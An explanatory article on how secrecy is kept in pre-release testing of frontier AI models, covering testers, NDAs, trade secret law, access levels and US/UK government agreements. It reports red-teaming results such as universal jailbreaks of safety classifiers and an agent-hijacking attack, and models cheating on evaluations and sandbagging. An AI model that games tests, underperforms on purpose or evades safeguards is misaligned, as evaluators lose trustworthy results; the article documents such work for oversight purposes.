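# Confidentiality in pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models

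## What testers see before release and how secrecy is protected

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Before releasing one, the larger developers usually let some outsiders test it, mainly to learn whether it could help someone cause serious harm, such as by launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards hold. These pre-deployment tests give the outsiders information that the developer treats as secret. Contracts, trade secret law and sometimes government classification limit what they may do with that information, and largely determine how much the public learns about the tests.

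### Who the testers are

Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models, the best known being the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Nine countries and the European Union belong to an international network of such institutes, according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). Membership alone does not give an institute access to unreleased models.

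Security agencies take part in testing when the subject is secret. A developer's staff cannot easily judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapon design is correct, because the correct answer is a state secret. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, accepts that outside testing may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers can lack the data and expertise.

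Private evaluators do much of the remaining testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit, studies models' ability to carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, specialises in cybersecurity. Responding to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and the US and UK institutes as outside testers. OpenAI also said that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (snapshots of a model still in development) and the final launch candidates.

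Developers also engage individual specialists. OpenAI (2025) describes a Red Teaming Network of outside experts, research institutions and civil society groups; red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that a panel of experts tried their own biological scenarios on a version of GPT-5 that answers any request, then scored how much the model would help a novice. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment does not depend on the result.

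### Why developers let them in

The most obvious reason to use outside testers is that people have limited trust in a company's claims about its own product. Outsiders also catch mistakes. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible and asked outside assessors to review the method. OpenAI changed the training process after they commented.

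Much of this testing is still voluntary, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A developer that fears a leak can therefore show the testers less. Hurel and colleagues describe a similar outcome, in which developers restrict access out of concern for security and evaluators then lack the information they need.

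### What can leak, and who would gain

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release (METR 2026). OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought (the model's full written reasoning, which developers usually hide from customers or summarise) and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Developers can share more in other engagements. Charnock and colleagues list training data, internal test results and the exact thresholds of safety filters among the things a developer might disclose. The table lists the main kinds of secret.

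| What leaks | How a tester might come to hold it | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Only through unusually deep access, or a breach of the developer's systems | States and competitors, which could run the model without paying to train it |
| Architecture and training methods | Briefings, or inference from detailed model outputs | States and competitors that want to build a similar model |
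| Safeguard designs | Documents about filters, or bypasses that the tester finds | Criminals and state hackers who want harmful help from the released model |
| Raw chains of thought | Special API access | Competitors, which could train their own models on the reasoning |
| Capability results | The tester's own measurements, or the developer's internal scores | Competitors, investors, and anyone choosing a model to misuse |
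| Customer names | Briefings about planned use | Rival sales teams, and attackers looking for a way in |
| Release dates | The timetable of the test | Competitors timing a launch, and people who bet or trade on the news |

Some of these secrets can leak without anyone handing over a document. Before a model picks its next piece of text, it computes a score for every candidate. The lists of scores all lie in a mathematical space whose dimension equals the width of the model's internal layers, so a tester who collects enough of them can work out the width. Charnock and colleagues cite this kind of reverse engineering as a risk of giving evaluators more than a model's text output. They also warn that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This is plausible, since METR alone has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta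 and Amazon.

The likelihood of any of this is still a matter of judgement. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak proprietary information. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, built their list of threats from expert workshops. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their real-world examples do not necessarily involve outside testers.

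Ordinary carelessness may be the more realistic worry. In an account of its precautions, METR (2026) warns staff about calendar entries that show up on meeting-room displays, forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge, and confirming that METR does not have access to a model. If staff deny access whenever a denial would be true, a listener can infer from the first "no comment" that a test is under way. METR also gives each unreleased model an animal codename, which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which company is involved.

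### Trade secrets and reasonable measures

Most entries in the table could qualify as trade secrets. A trade secret needs no registration and lasts only as long as the information stays secret. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any business or technical information counts if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret". The information must also have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. It can take any form, and even facts that an employee has memorised may qualify, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*.

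Under Article 2 of *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible in the circles that normally deal with it, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret by the person lawfully in control of it. The two definitions would cover much the same material. A bad safety result is a harder case under both, because secrecy spares the developer embarrassment and it is not obvious that this counts as the kind of value either definition requires. A lawyer could argue that the secrecy does have commercial value because competitors would profit if the result became known.

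The definition of a trade secret requires reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so an owner who takes none has no trade secret. An owner can also lose one by sharing it carelessly. *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) concerned pesticide data that the chemical company Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that such data could be property, but said that an owner who discloses a secret to people "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information" loses the right entirely. The Court reasoned that the right consists in being able to exclude others, so the owner has no right left once others may use the data, even if the data are still useful to the owner.

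Without a contract, an evaluator who deduced a model's architecture from its outputs might well be free to publish it. US law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper means of learning a secret. EU law, in WIPO's summary, likewise allows people to learn a secret by testing a product lawfully in their possession, unless they have accepted a valid duty to limit such testing.

Security measures should match the value of the secret, but courts do not expect them to be perfect, or "heroic", as IPWatchdog's *Definition of a ‘Trade Secret’ Under the DTSA* (2016) puts it. A defendant can always name a further step the owner failed to take. A developer that gives testers access to a model worth billions would therefore want to show a court more than a signed agreement. Accounts that expire automatically and logs of who opened which file would help.

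The owner of a misappropriated trade secret can sue for an injunction and damages under section 1836 of title 18 of the US Code. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may also award additional damages of up to twice that amount. Deliberate theft of a trade secret is also a federal crime.

### What a non-disclosure agreement adds

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that limits how someone may use and share confidential information. It creates the duty of confidence that trade secret law requires, and it usually covers much more than trade secrets. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work product, the terms of the contract and anything the tester learns about OpenAI's business. A tester's finding about an unreleased model is therefore OpenAI's confidential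 information as soon as the tester makes it.

The purpose clause allows the tester to use this material only to perform services for OpenAI. Under the duration clause, most obligations end two years after disclosure, but those covering a trade secret last as long as it remains one. The usual exceptions apply to information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that it lawfully received from someone else. The tester may also disclose information if a court orders it.

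The clause that matters most to the public requires testers to get OpenAI's written approval before they publish non-commercial research. Under one excerpt, testers need this approval only for results from versions of a model other than the one OpenAI has released to everyone. OpenAI does not normally release reduced-safeguard versions, which have some refusals or filters removed so that testers can measure what the model is able to do. Results from these versions can therefore stay under OpenAI's control after the launch. The excerpts appear to come from more than one form of contract, so it is possible that no tester signed all of them.

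NDAs commonly contain two further clauses, for which OpenAI published no text. One requires the tester to return or destroy the material when the work ends. The other covers remedies, and often has the tester agree in advance that a leak would cause harm that money cannot repair, which makes it easier for the developer to get an injunction. However, an NDA binds only those who signed it. To pursue a stranger who received the leaked material, the developer must rely on trade secret law and show that the stranger knew, or had reason to know, where it came from.

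### Memoranda and classification

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a written statement of how parties intend to cooperate, and it is often not legally binding. If a party ignores a non-binding MOU, it damages the relationship, but the other side cannot sue for breach of contract. However, a document titled "memorandum" can contain a confidentiality clause that the parties meant to be enforceable. Where the tester is a US agency, a criminal statute also punishes officials who leak trade secrets, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in the Monsanto case that the statute gives a company no guarantee without an express promise of confidentiality.

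Officials can classify information without a confidentiality agreement if they judge that its release would damage national security. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may then see it. US officials can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A developer's weights do not become classified merely because they are dangerous, but a government's test questions and the results it derives from them can be classified. A developer whose staff lack clearances may therefore be unable to read a report on its own model.

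### An invented example

This example is fictional. Larkspur, a developer in California, lends its unreleased model Heron to Calder, a private evaluator, for two weeks. Their NDA covers everything about Heron and requires Calder to get Larkspur's approval before publishing and to delete its copies at the end. In a separate, non-binding MOU, they express hope of working together on later models. The MOU has no confidentiality clause. A government agency also lends Calder's cleared staff some classified questions about chemical weapons, which they put to Heron on a secure government system.

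| What Calder sees | What protects it | What follows a leak |
|---|---|---|
| The thresholds at which Heron's filter blocks a request | The NDA and trade secret law | An injunction and damages against Calder, and a claim against anyone who knowingly spreads them |
| Heron's raw chains of thought | The NDA, and probably trade secret law | The same claims, including against a competitor that knowingly trains a model on them |
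| A finding that the reduced-safeguard version cheated on a third of its tests | The NDA; trade secret status is doubtful | A contract claim against Calder, and probably none against a newspaper that prints the finding |
| The classified questions and Heron's answers | Classification | Prosecution and loss of clearance, at the government's choice and not Larkspur's |
| The release month of Larkspur's next model, mentioned in a call about future work | Only the MOU | Probably no legal remedy, though Larkspur can stop working with Calder |

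Of the items disclosed, Larkspur would most regret the release month. Its lawyers could argue that the circumstances of the call implied a duty of confidence. Calder's lawyers would answer that Larkspur had signed an NDA for Heron, so it knew how to protect information when it wanted to. Larkspur has good claims over the filter thresholds, and an injunction may take down the page that shows them. But people who had seen the page would still know the thresholds, so Larkspur would have to rebuild the filter whatever the court decided.

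Future users of Heron might reasonably want to know about the cheating result, and the remedies do not address that interest. US law protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official to report a suspected breach of law, but a poor test result is not in itself a breach.

### Secrecy as the price of access

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the same difficulty. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI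 had shared. Readers who have not seen those scores can check only the part of the argument based on the trend.

OpenAI also had to approve the report. METR describes an informal understanding that OpenAI would review it for confidentiality, not for its conclusions, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But METR tells readers that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing any view of the risk that relied on confidential material, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

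There are good reasons to withhold some of what testers learn. Publishing a working method for getting past a safety filter, for example, would immediately help criminals. When members of the international network of institutes discussed how much evaluators should share, UK AISI recorded the question as open. But a developer may also withhold a passage because it would help a competitor or make the developer look bad. Under the contracts described here, the developer decides which passages to remove, and outsiders can't tell its reasons from the gaps in a published report, so they have to trust it.

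## API testing and pre-release access compared

A developer decides how much a tester can see before it removes anything from the tester's report. API testing and pre-release access overlap, although people sometimes describe that decision as a choice between them. An API (application programming interface) lets someone send prompts to a model on the developer's servers and receive its outputs, without seeing the model itself. Any paying customer can do this with a released model. A tester with pre-release access usually does the same with an unreleased one, through a private API. Most outside evaluations still worked this way in September 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

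A customer and a pre-release tester may type the same prompts into almost the same interface, but they do so at different times, with different safeguards on and different information from the developer about the model. The customer accepts standard terms of service, while the tester normally signs an NDA. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that outside access of every kind depends largely on the developer's discretion. Some companies do not name their testers. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessments without saying who did them.

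### Three dimensions of access

In their January 2026 paper on dangerous-capability tests, Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

Testers can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the raw chain of thought. Grey-box access also gives them a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigned to each piece of text, or lets them fine-tune it (train it further) on their own data. White-box access lets them see the activations (the intermediate values the model computes) and the gradients (how a change to each parameter would affect the result).

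A developer can give testers a little or a lot of information about its training data, the set-up in which the model will run, its own test results, or its safeguards. For test results, the least it can offer is an assurance without supporting detail. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A more open developer would describe its test methods, and the most open would share full reports and transcripts.

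The time allowed ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. The paper combines the three dimensions into Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the previous level.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, including checkpoints, reduced-safeguard versions and raw chains of thought | Mostly minimal, but with some detail on how filters work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
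| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over sampling, output probabilities, filter responses | Tool configurations, description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, the filters themselves | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test |

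The levels come from published evaluation reports, earlier research and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term precisely. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum, though they accept that others could read the Code differently. They worked only from public information, so some testers may have had deeper access than the paper records.

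Practice falls furthest short on time. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a week or less, well below even AL1, to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, reports that automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting the results. Full red-teaming by experts could take several weeks. A week therefore leaves time for little beyond automated tests, and AISI warned against making strong claims based on those alone. To save time, its staff wrote and approved their experiments, and even draft reports, before they received the model.

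Depth of access was less consistent. Developers had offered parts of AL2 at different times, including fine-tuning and output probabilities. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, and of no developer that had allowed more than 20 business days for testing.

Charnock and colleagues leave developers to choose an access level according to their priorities and the risk the model poses. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, because they think it unlikely to create significant security risks and expect existing measures, such as controlled APIs and NDAs, to handle the remaining risks. A developer can offer different levels on different dimensions, but a higher level on one does not fully make up for a lower level on another. For example, detailed documents are of little use to a tester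 who has no time to read them, and a tester with full knowledge of the training data would still not easily find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) through prompts alone.

The judgement about AL2 seems reasonable, since developers have already supplied several of its parts separately. The case for AL3 is weaker, because the evidence for white-box testing comes from models whose weights are already public. Longer tests also have a drawback, since the developer may change the model during testing and release a version the tester did not see.

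### One test at four depths

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The tester has 200 questions about the laboratory work and a marking scheme written by experts. The scores below are invented.

The tester starts with the public API, after release. The model answers 20 questions correctly and refuses most of the others. The tester can conclude that a customer who asks directly gets little help, but cannot tell whether the model is unable to answer the refused questions or is only blocked by its safeguards. Someone who gets past the safeguards might learn much more. The developer exposes nothing beyond what it already sells to the public, but the result comes too late to affect the release.

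A score of 20 is just as ambiguous when the tester has a private API to the unreleased version with the same safeguards. The developer can still delay the launch or strengthen the filters, which is the advantage of testing before release. However, the tester learns that the model exists, roughly how capable it is and perhaps when it will come out. The tester also needs to know which version it has tested. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) warn that a developer could submit one version and release another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that discloses nothing else about it.

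Next, the developer supplies a version with reduced safeguards, and the score rises to 150. The model evidently has much of the knowledge, and the safeguards account for the difference. If the score had stayed at 20, the tester would have had some evidence that the model was not capable. The evidence would have been stronger if the raw chain of thought showed the model trying and failing, though better prompts or tools might still have raised the score. AISI considers access to a reduced-safeguard version essential, along with the ability to turn safeguards on and off. But the tester now has access to a model that will help with dangerous work, and anyone who stole the tester's login could use it.

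Access to internals makes the measurement more precise. If the model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.7, a tester who can see the probabilities can read that number directly. A tester who sees only sampled answers has to estimate it, and after 100 samples the estimate has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The gain is smaller if the model reasons at length before answering, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it happened to produce.

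Access to a model's internals also helps testers detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Fine-tuning may bring out knowledge that prompts did not, and activations may contain signs that the model is holding back. If the model still scores low after these checks, testers can be more confident in the result, though AISI thinks the science is too young for any test to certify a model as safe. Giving this access risks revealing the model's architecture and possibly some of its parameters, and handing over the weights gives the tester the whole model. The developer can limit the risk by keeping the weights on its servers and returning activations through an API.

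Some risks come from how a developer uses a model, not from the model itself. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock, Williams and colleagues call this an embedded assessment, and note that an evaluator in the office may overhear information unrelated to the test. But working on site does not guarantee deep access to a model. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI that summer investigating a security incident, they could not query the model involved.

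### Outside researchers and safe harbours

Many researchers test public APIs without any special arrangement. They have signed no NDA, so they do not need the developer's approval to publish. However, the terms of service often forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Testing whether the safeguards work requires such attempts, so researchers who do it may lose their accounts or face legal action.

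*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that developers promise not to punish good-faith research. The same team's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), published by Stanford HAI, reports that none of the seven large developers they reviewed offered comprehensive protection. They also found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, but this gives researchers limited reassurance because they cannot know in advance whether the company will enforce a rule. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour.

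Conventional security researchers have had some legal protection since 2022, when the US Department of Justice said it would no longer seek charges over good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, a test that makes a chatbot give dangerous advice may not involve breaking into anything.

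In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to exempt researchers from some restrictive terms, to refrain from legal action against them, and to support them if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. The safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers but does not name any company that had adopted the framework.

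OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside security research, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and decides which of them to engage. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities in its disclosure policy, but asks them to notify the company and coordinate the timing.

A safe harbour would protect outsiders' freedom to report what they find, but it would not give them a reduced-safeguard version of a model or earlier access to one. In the example above, an outside researcher could publish the score of 20 the next day, but a contracted tester might need the developer's permission to publish the score of 150, which is far more informative about the danger.

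### Keeping the testers' questions secret

Testers also have reasons to keep their questions and scoring methods secret. Questions sent through a developer's API pass through the developer's computers and may be logged. If they later enter the training data, the next model can score well without being more capable in general. A developer that knows the scoring method can also tune a model to it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen programming its cars to recognise an official emissions test and behave differently during it. Governments also worry that their questions about weapons may contain dangerous information.

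Bucknall and colleagues call the conflict a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. P_M is the information the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E is the information the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is the information the owner requires from the evaluator. The problem is mutual when each party requires some information that the other wants to keep private, so that P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty.

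In the weapons test, the first overlap includes the reduced-safeguard version. The second arises because the developer wants to check that nobody is misusing that version, and the obvious way to do so is to read the prompts. A developer has more reason to monitor testers when it gives them deeper access.

Some testers hold back their best questions to keep them private. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and kept the fully private set off the company's API.

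The simplest remedy is a promise not to keep logs, which AISI has asked for. Signatories to the EU Code commit not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Some developers also offer certain customers "zero data retention". Bucknall and colleagues could not determine whether outside evaluators get this, and doubted that a tester could verify it. They knew of no cryptographic way to prove that an API's operator is not keeping logs.

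Another remedy is to run the model inside a government's own secure system, so that the questions never reach the developer. This protects the tester but leaves the developer less protected, because the weights, or at least a sealed copy of them, must leave its servers and it can no longer see what the tester is doing. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that could see both sides' information and tell each only what it needs to know, but developers would have to give up some control to it. Sealed hardware might eventually make a similar arrangement possible without a third party.

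There is a good case for letting developers see more of the tests. After reading the final report of an outside audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that collaboration has this benefit, but would rather get it by telling testers more about the model, even if testers then spend time rediscovering things the developer knows. They also suggest accrediting evaluators, because secret methods are hard for the public to check. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still described the problem of protecting both sides as "broadly unexplored".

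### The 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic

The most detailed public accounts of deep pre-release access cover tests that CAISI and AISI carried out under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies described the work on 12 September 2025.

Anthropic gave the two institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to get past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers received models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on a weakly protected model and then refine it against stronger protections. They also received details of the safeguards' design, a record of known vulnerabilities, and the specific requests that Anthropic's policy prohibits.

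Anthropic also let the testers see the classifiers' scores. An attacker learns little from a block alone, but a score shows whether the latest change brought the prompt closer to getting through. Seeing the scores makes testing much faster, and would also speed up attacks by a criminal who obtained them.

The testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the filters missed them, including a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many different requests. Anthropic says it patched some weaknesses and improved detection of others. It restructured the safeguards in response to the universal jailbreak, to address the whole class of attack.

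AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent (which operates a computer for the user) and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company shared prototype safeguards, models with reduced safeguards, internal policy guidance and the chains of thought of the models that monitor for misuse. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The teams met roughly weekly, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds of testing.

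AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded with product fixes, changes to policy enforcement, and further classifier training. According to OpenAI, AISI believed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that anyone developing a universal attack would by then trigger many warnings and probably be banned. OpenAI also notes that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without special access. A vulnerability found with bans turned off is worth fixing, but it does not show that an ordinary attacker would have found it.

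CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent combined both kinds of access. Its team used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product. The team found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, but combining them with a technique for hijacking AI agents produced an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

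None of the parties compared these results with those of a similar team using only the public API, so it is hard to say how many of the flaws were found because of the deeper access. The institutes' own statements add little. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that AISI's evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details of safeguards, and refers readers to the companies' websites for the rest. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, does the same. The linked accounts of what the two governments found were written by the companies they had tested.

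## The US testing agreements with five developers

CAISI could test OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models in 2025 because both companies had signed agreements with it in 2024. By May 2026 it also had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. All five developers take part voluntarily. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from two government press releases, one of which the government took down within a week.

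### From two agreements to five

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first two agreements on 29 August 2024. Each company signed an MOU under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the MOUs as "non-legally binding", a point not covered in NIST's announcement.

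Both companies welcomed the arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level", according to the trade publication SC Media. Anthropic had already let the UK institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The UK institute shared its results with its US counterpart, so the US government learned about an unreleased Anthropic model before announcing any agreement with the company.

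Information also moves between US agencies. In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The founding members included the Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They contribute specialists and equipment, develop tests together and carry out joint red-teaming. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

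Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025 and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. CAISI announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed the work with OpenAI and Anthropic was continuing under "updated MOUs". Neither statement specified which terms had changed.

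*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website by 11 May. The link led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. In *It feels like early COVID* (CNN, August 2026), Gold cited unnamed sources who said the White House had requested the deletion because it thought the announcement would conflict with an executive order that President Trump was planning to sign. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate voluntary programme for reviewing powerful models before release.

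The deletion does not seem to have ended the agreements. CAISI was still testing frontier models in July, according to two sources cited in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis in the AI policy publication Transformer.

### What officials have disclosed about the terms

The press releases summarise the agreements without reproducing them, and it is unclear whether anyone has published any of the five in full. The table lists what NIST has disclosed and what its announcements leave open.

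| Subject | What NIST has disclosed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | CAISI can test models before and after release | How early it gets a model, for how long, and whether a developer must submit every major model |
| Safeguards | Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or no safeguards | Whether any agreement requires them to |
| Testers | Evaluators from across government may take part | Whether a developer can object to a particular agency |
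| Setting | The agreements support testing in classified environments | How much a developer learns about classified results |
| Results | CAISI gives feedback, and product improvements are voluntary | Who owns the results, and whether a developer can stop CAISI from publishing them |
| Confidentiality | Nothing specific | Whether there is a binding clause, and what happens to the material if an agreement ends |

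NIST also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. It did not break the total down by developer, and the total may include tests done after release, so it is hard to tell how often CAISI had a chance to influence a launch.

CAISI has published only a small part of this work. In late 2024, it and the UK institute issued joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Later reports covered Chinese models, including DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could test these models without an agreement and publish the results without the company's consent.

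It is also hard to tell how much CAISI's private work has achieved. Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This is some evidence that the UK institute has been more effective, but a company could not publish the results of a classified test, so the comparison may understate what CAISI found.

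### What binds the officials who test

Whatever the agreements say about confidentiality, a criminal statute applies to the federal employees who carry out the tests. Section 1905 of title 18 of the US Code (*Disclosure of confidential information generally*), usually called the Trade Secrets Act, makes it an offence for them to disclose certain business information they learn through their work "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law".

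Despite its name, the Act covers more than trade secrets. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Combs Waterkotte, it also protects confidential figures about a company's income and spending, and information about its "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus". A planned release date may be hard to defend as a trade secret, but a prosecutor could argue that it concerns the company's operations. An offender can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both, and must be removed from their government job.

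In a 1979 case involving the carmaker Chrysler, the Supreme Court held that companies have no right to sue under the Act, though they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute a leak, and it is part of the same government as the official who leaked. The Act also covers only disclosures "not authorized by law", so it doesn't prohibit those that another statute or a valid regulation permits.

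The Act may not cover everyone who takes part in testing. It applies mainly to federal officers and employees, but contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories and employ the scientists there. A laboratory scientist who leaked a model's architecture might not be covered. The scientist's employment contract would still apply, as would classification rules if the work was secret.

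### Cooperative research agreements

Federal laboratories can also protect a company's information by signing a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with the company under section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code. Both sides can contribute staff, equipment and know-how. The company can also contribute money, but the laboratory cannot pay the company.

The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner under a CRADA. It may also protect results of the joint research for up to five years after they are produced, if they would have counted as trade secrets or confidential commercial information had the partner supplied them. This protection can include an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request government records.

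The five-year rule matters because the government produces the results of its own tests, so a developer might struggle to claim them as its own confidential information. For example, CAISI might find that a reduced-safeguard version of a model can complete 60% of the steps in a simulated cyberattack. Under a CRADA, CAISI could withhold that figure if it was commercially sensitive enough, but the statute does not require it to.

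Five years is a long time in this field. A laboratory that produced a result on the day ChatGPT launched in November 2022 could have protected it until November 2027. People deciding whether to use the model would not have seen the result, which by 2027 would be mainly of historical interest.

The five testing agreements are not known to be cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). Officials have called the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda of understanding (MOUs), and neither of NIST's announcements mentions a CRADA. NIST did require a CRADA from companies that joined its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a research group whose members have included OpenAI and Anthropic since February 2024. CAISI could presumably sign a CRADA for a particular project while leaving the MOU in place, but there is no public evidence that it has done so.

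### If a developer withdraws or an official leaks

If the current agreements are non-binding, as Jackson described the 2024 versions, CAISI cannot sue a developer that stops sharing its models. No other law requires the developer to share them, since, as Transformer notes, nobody at the companies or in the federal government is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. CAISI could still test the developer's released products, but it would lose access to early versions and versions with reduced safeguards.

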